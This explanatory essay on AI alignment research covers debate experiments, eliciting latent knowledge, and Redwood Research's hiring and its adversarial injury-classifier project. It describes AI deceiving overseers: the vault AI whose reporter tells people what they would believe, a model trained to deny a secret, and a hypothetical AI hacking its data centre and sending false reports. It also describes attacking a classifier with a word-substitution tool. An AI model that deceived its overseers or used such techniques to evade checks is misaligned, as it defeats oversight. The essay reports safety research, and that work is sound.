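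Christiano wrote in 2023 that he had also misjudged how large models would need to be for debate and decomposition, the splitting of hard tasks into easier ones, to start working in interesting ways. He had expected models the size of Curie to be enough, and said he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Curie was a smaller GPT-3 model, commonly estimated to have about 6.7 billion parameters. A hundred times that is 670 billion, nearly four times the size of the full GPT-3. Christiano thought this gave critics their best argument that his work had little impact, since researchers could have waited for better models and spent the time on something that already worked.

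Models are now good enough for researchers to test debate properly, and the results are modest. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

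In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges gave the right answer 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it, which still left them wrong on about two questions in five. Their accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant. AI judges weaker than the debaters gained little in most settings and sometimes got worse. This matters because the book project and most plans for training with debate need AI to do much of the judging.

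The gap in ability between judge and debater may be the harder limit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one, including debate. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less often as the stronger system improved. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems work together, instead of competing, to reduce a disagreement to a few simple points that a weak judge can check. That would suit honest systems well, but it is less clear why a system trying to mislead the judge would cooperate.

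Theorists have made more progress on the obfuscated argument. Newer protocols can protect an honest debater from it if small changes in the intermediate probabilities don't change the answer. The protocols also need people to judge the basic questions reliably, and the human experiments give some reason to doubt that they can.

### Getting at what a model knows

Christiano wrote in the post that the biggest open problem in the conceptual work was how, or whether, human overseers could use "knowledge" that a model had picked up in training. He pursued this question at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he started after leaving OpenAI. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem through a story about a diamond.

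An AI guards the diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It considers many plans and predicts what the camera will show after each one, and people choose the plan with the best-looking result. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera. People see a diamond in both cases, but the AI must in some sense know about the picture, or it could not predict what the camera will show.

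The obvious remedy is to train a part of the AI, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using simple cases where people are sure of the answer. But two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator puts what the AI believes into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe. They give the same answers in every case that people understand, but different answers when a plan is clever enough to fool the person.

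More data of the same kind won't separate the human simulator from the direct translator, and labelling mistakes make things worse. If people label 1,000 cases and get three wrong, the human simulator can match all 1,000 labels while the direct translator matches only 997, so training favours the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues looked for a method that would work even in the worst case. They hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress on a solution or understand clearly why the problem was hard.

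*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal result on the second of these. It proves that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct, because the agent could always have learned to give the answers that people would judge to be true. The theorem does not show that honest agents are unlikely, and it does not rule out methods that look inside the model.

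Some evidence suggests that models contain information about what is true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews studies in which models could estimate whether their own answers were right, and others in which researchers could predict whether a statement was true from a model's internal activity, even when the model's output was misleading. The paper proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it which kind is evaluating it, so that developers can later ask for the behaviour an ideal evaluator would reward. This relies on the model having the right concept of an ideal evaluator, and ensuring that it does is close to the original problem.

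Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, took a more practical approach and built models with secrets. One model replied as if it knew that the user was a woman, but denied knowing this when asked. The researchers then tested ways to help another AI, acting as an auditor, guess the secret. The most effective was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which often got it to reveal what it would not say when asked. The researchers could check every guess because they had planted the secrets themselves, whereas with the vault nobody outside the AI knows the right answer.

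## How Redwood Research and others hired engineers afterwards

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, started in 2021 to do applied alignment research, which means taking a proposed alignment method and trying to make it work on real models. Reflection had done much the same at OpenAI, and some of the same people took part. Christiano sat on Redwood's three-person board, and Redwood went to him and Ajeya Cotra for research advice more often than to anyone else. In *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*, he disclosed that he had also proposed Redwood's first big project. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, had been a machine learning engineer on OpenAI's alignment team and had worked on GPT-3 and several alignment projects there.

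In a public question session in October 2021, when it had ten staff, Redwood Research said that its projects needed expertise very similar to that behind OpenAI's summarisation work, and that its team had this expertise. It mentioned the skills of getting a model to classify text better, reasoning about how an experiment resembled the problem of aligning a far stronger AI, and deciding how to give feedback to the people labelling data. It did not think a shortage of top machine learning researchers was holding back this research or had held back the summarisation project.

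These links consist of people, advice and a project idea. No record shows whether the 2020 advertisement itself influenced Redwood. Anyone who had worked at OpenAI or took advice from Christiano could have learned about this kind of research without reading the advertisement.

Redwood also had no product of the kind Christiano had counted on. Reflection could put a method into OpenAI's API, but Redwood needed other companies to adopt its methods. It assumed that a company would use an alignment technique if the pressure to do so outweighed the inconvenience, and it hoped to reduce the inconvenience. For example, machine learning researchers tend to dislike dealing with human labelers, so they may neglect methods that require labelers. Redwood wanted to solve such practical problems in advance and to have people ready with experience using the methods. It expected companies to do most research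 like the summarisation project themselves, because they would need it for their products.

### Whom Redwood wanted

In the same session, someone asked how a software engineer with almost no exposure to machine learning could become a useful member of Redwood's technical staff. Redwood suggested aiming for infrastructure work, which would probably be easier to learn than machine learning. It wanted people who could build web systems quickly and well, and some had already learned to do this by programming as a hobby. It advised most others to find a job that would give them practice, such as general backend work at a startup, and to take on more responsibility whenever they could. This gave engineers clearer guidance on how to qualify than Reflection had in 2020.

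Redwood was unsure how many of its technical staff needed to understand and care a lot about existential risk, and could imagine the right share being anywhere from 10% to 90%. Almost all the talent was outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, so Redwood wanted to pay competitive salaries to recruit there. But according to an anonymous critique from 2023, it hired almost exclusively from within the movement.

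When asked about obstacles over the next five years, Redwood first listed the difficulty of hiring people who could do all of the following: lead machine learning projects, carry them out and work out how best to attack alignment problems. Redwood thought it could manage without the field's top researchers, but it needed people who could run research, a skill that engineers who build good web systems don't necessarily have. Another Redwood hiring notice ranked vacancies by how much it wanted more applications at the time. Research and engineering staff came second, after a generalist for Redwood and the shared office it ran.

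In December 2021 Redwood held a three-week machine learning bootcamp in Berkeley. Redwood received about 500 applications and expanded the bootcamp from 20 places to 30, but still rejected many people it considered promising. Buck Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer, later remembered about 40 participants. Two months before the bootcamp, Redwood had guessed that 30 to 100 people would move into alignment research motivated by existential risk if the right institutions existed. The response suggests that willing people were less scarce than places where they could learn the work, although applying for a three-week course is a much smaller commitment than changing careers.

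Shlegeris had attended a coding bootcamp at 19, and wanted to reproduce the energy of a room full of people programming all day with help available when they got stuck. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, he attributed about 70% of the motivation for the course to helping people who were already interested in AI safety get jobs and do them better. He thought many participants, perhaps most, now worked in the field, but acknowledged a lot of them would have done so anyway. Ryan Greenblatt, who had come to write teaching material and help with the course, ended up joining Redwood's research.

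Redwood's bootcamp also helped other organisations hire. In 2023 a member of ARC Evals, which later became METR, wrote that the bootcamp and related programmes were the group's biggest source of hires. Three employees and two people on work trials had come through them.

### What Anthropic and DeepMind asked for

Christiano had written that his team was short of both researchers and engineers. In 2021, Andy Jones of Anthropic made a more emphatic appeal, writing that the company's safety work was short of engineers specifically. Jones argued that GPT-3 had turned part of AI safety into an experimental subject, and that the experiments ran on custom software of hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines, of a kind few people in the field had built.

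Jones named only two hard requirements, being a great software engineer and being easy to get on with. His test of the first was a substantial contribution to a major machine learning library, which resembled his and his colleagues' daily work. This test measures skill far better than a degree does, but it does little to help someone who falls short. One reader with more than five years' experience as an average engineer asked how to reach the standard. Jones had meant to publish advice on this alongside the appeal, but found it much harder to write than he expected.

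He also thought that many engineers applied for the wrong jobs. They expected researchers to have the interesting ideas and engineers to tidy up the code afterwards, so they applied as researchers and did badly when employers judged them on research. Anthropic drew no hard line between the two roles, because even a first prototype needed serious engineering.

DeepMind's two alignment teams advertised in 2022 for research scientists, research engineers and software engineers. These roles overlapped there too, and research engineers could propose and lead projects. But Rohin Shah of the Alignment team said he could imagine hiring a research scientist who did only all right in the machine learning interview and rather badly in the coding one, if their past work and other interviews showed excellent conceptual reasoning. Many of the team's projects were mainly conceptual. Shah still wanted candidates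 to have some practical knowledge, because he did not trust conceptual reasoning from someone who understood little about how AI systems work.

His reply was about scientists, so it does not contradict what Jones said about engineers, but it does show that the need for engineers depended on the kind of research. DeepMind's other team, Scalable Alignment, worked with large language models and was building towards debate. The team valued experience with large shared codebases, but it also wanted cognitive scientists, who needed no background in machine learning, to design experiments on people.

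DeepMind was also stricter than Redwood about motivation. Its application form asked candidates why they were interested in alignment, because the team received so many applications that it had to filter out people who weren't interested.

### The injury project

Redwood's first project is an example of what a team like this could do. It trained a system to continue a story without ever adding an injury. The injuries stood in for a catastrophe that a powerful AI must not cause even once. Unlike the summarisation work, which had tried to improve a model's typical output, this project tried to eliminate the worst outputs.

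*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes a system in which one language model took three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced or worsened an injury. If the estimate was too high, the system discarded the sentence and generated others until one scored low enough.

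The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 examples that people had labelled. It then ran three rounds of adversarial training, each time looking for examples that fooled the classifier, adding them to the training data and training again.

- Contractors wrote 1,492 passages by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would score below 5%.
- GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and people labelled the 12,514 results.
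- Contractors produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the most influential words. Clicking on a word brought up possible replacements, with those that lowered the classifier's score the most at the top.

Without the filter, about 2.4% of completions on ordinary test prompts contained an injury. With the first classifier, before any adversarial training, the estimate fell to 0.003%. This estimate gives extra weight to prompts such as fight scenes, where the system may go through 20 completions before accepting one and so has more chances to let an injury through.

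Most of this improvement came from setting a strict threshold. The team rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury, which also discarded around a quarter of the harmless ones. The stories lost little quality. In the final version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues report that people preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49% to 50% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

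Adversarial training did not measurably improve the classifier's reliability on ordinary text. The estimated failure rate afterwards was 0.002%, but the first and last classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in the test set, too few to show a difference. Training made deliberate attacks harder, though they still succeeded. The average time a contractor needed to fool the classifier rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it.

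After publication, Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, used the tool for about 40 minutes and found a completion that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to get through.

### Why it fell short

Ziegler told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing". He was blunter in Redwood's retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which he published as dmz (2022). He wrote that the project had fallen well short of its target and produced much less progress on alignment than the team had hoped, though it had been a useful learning experience. He did not consider the results good evidence that adversarial training fails, because poor choices in the training process could explain them.

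One such choice was to tell the contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. They mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a vague reference to a throat cut the day before, so the classifier saw few blatant injuries in disguise and did not learn to catch them. The team also updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. The models were small, too. Even after adversarial training, the classifier gave less than a 50% chance of injury to over 99% of the adversarial examples held back for checking, although most contained an injury.

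dmz also regretted the task itself. A classifier could let an injury through simply because it had misunderstood the sentence, and a larger model would have made fewer such mistakes without teaching anyone much about alignment. The catastrophes that worried Redwood would require an AI to do something difficult on purpose, such as hacking its data centre and sending its operators false reports.

The team made a more basic mistake early on, when it trained its story generator on the first part of a fan fiction archive sorted by file path. That part consisted mostly of stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. By the time anyone wanted to fix this, all the data depended on the generator's output, so the team carried on. A careful engineer might have caught the problem by looking through the sample. But engineering was mostly the project's strong point. The team built a working attack tool and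 collected two labels for each of 100,000 test examples. Its most serious errors were in deciding what to measure, what to ask the contractors for and when to retrain.

The anonymous critics of 2023 blamed a lack of senior machine learning researchers. Redwood's most experienced one had joined after four years at OpenAI, which they compared to having just finished a doctorate. They called the failure of the injury project "wholly unsurprising". Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to protect image classifiers from changes that people can barely see, and the best defence on a standard test still got fewer than half the images right. Redwood had let its attackers write anything they liked, which is harder to defend against. The critics thought more reading and some conversations with specialists could have saved a lot of time and money.

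Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, replied that one could tell a story like this about any ambitious project after it failed. People had advised him against many of his own most successful projects because they expected them to fail. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but carried out the work badly. In his view, it had taken on two hard goals at once, defending against unrestricted attacks and using a definition of catastrophe that only people could apply, when it should have started with the simplest version of the first. Steinhardt had advised Redwood on the follow-up work, so he was not a neutral judge, but he criticized that work too. It went on for several months with less progress than the team wanted, and he thought one or two months should have been enough to decide to stop.

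He also conceded to the critics that some of the delay came from not knowing the literature, and that the team once spent a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a standard problem. The critics agreed that the choice of problem had not been the mistake.

The argument about credentials was less conclusive. Neel Nanda, who studies how AI models work internally, said he would respect four years at a top AI laboratory notably more than a new doctorate. But he also thought Redwood should have put more weight on machine learning experience when hiring, especially for the injury project. Another commenter objected that senior researchers were among the scarcest people in alignment, so telling Redwood to hire some was not very useful advice. If that is right, it also weakens the claim that the field mainly lacked engineers.

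Shlegeris and Greenblatt later criticised Redwood's early research in similar terms. Shlegeris wished it had begun with a one-month project that nobody would mind doing badly. Greenblatt thought many of the mistakes in Redwood's second line of research, on understanding what happens inside models, came from "just generically not being very good researchers". In his view, they lacked good instincts about which ideas to pursue first and when to give up on one.

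Competition for staff also contributed to Redwood overstating the injury results in its first announcement, for which it later apologised. Shlegeris said that Redwood had been competing with Anthropic for several hires and had felt pressure to look strong and competent. He came to think that it should have relied on very high standards of accuracy and honesty to attract people who cared about them.

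### What OpenAI asks for now

OpenAI's current job advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment*, is far more specific about qualifications than Christiano's was. It lists a doctorate or equivalent research experience, strong engineering skills, particularly with large machine learning systems, and a deep understanding of alignment methods. These describe who might do well and aren't strict requirements, but a good web developer with no research experience would have little reason to think the job was meant for them. The job pays $295,000 to $500,000 a year plus equity, though one advertisement can't show how hard it is to find people with these qualifications.

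Engineering is still a large part of the work. OpenAI uses a single advertisement for research engineers and research scientists, and it mentions building interfaces for collecting data, as Reflection's engineers did in 2020. It puts more emphasis on turning a vague question about a model's behaviour into an experiment and deciding what the evidence supports. It also lists finding new ways to use AI in alignment research as a duty. As AI does more of the coding, the job depends more on choosing the right experiment, which Redwood's engineers found harder than building one.
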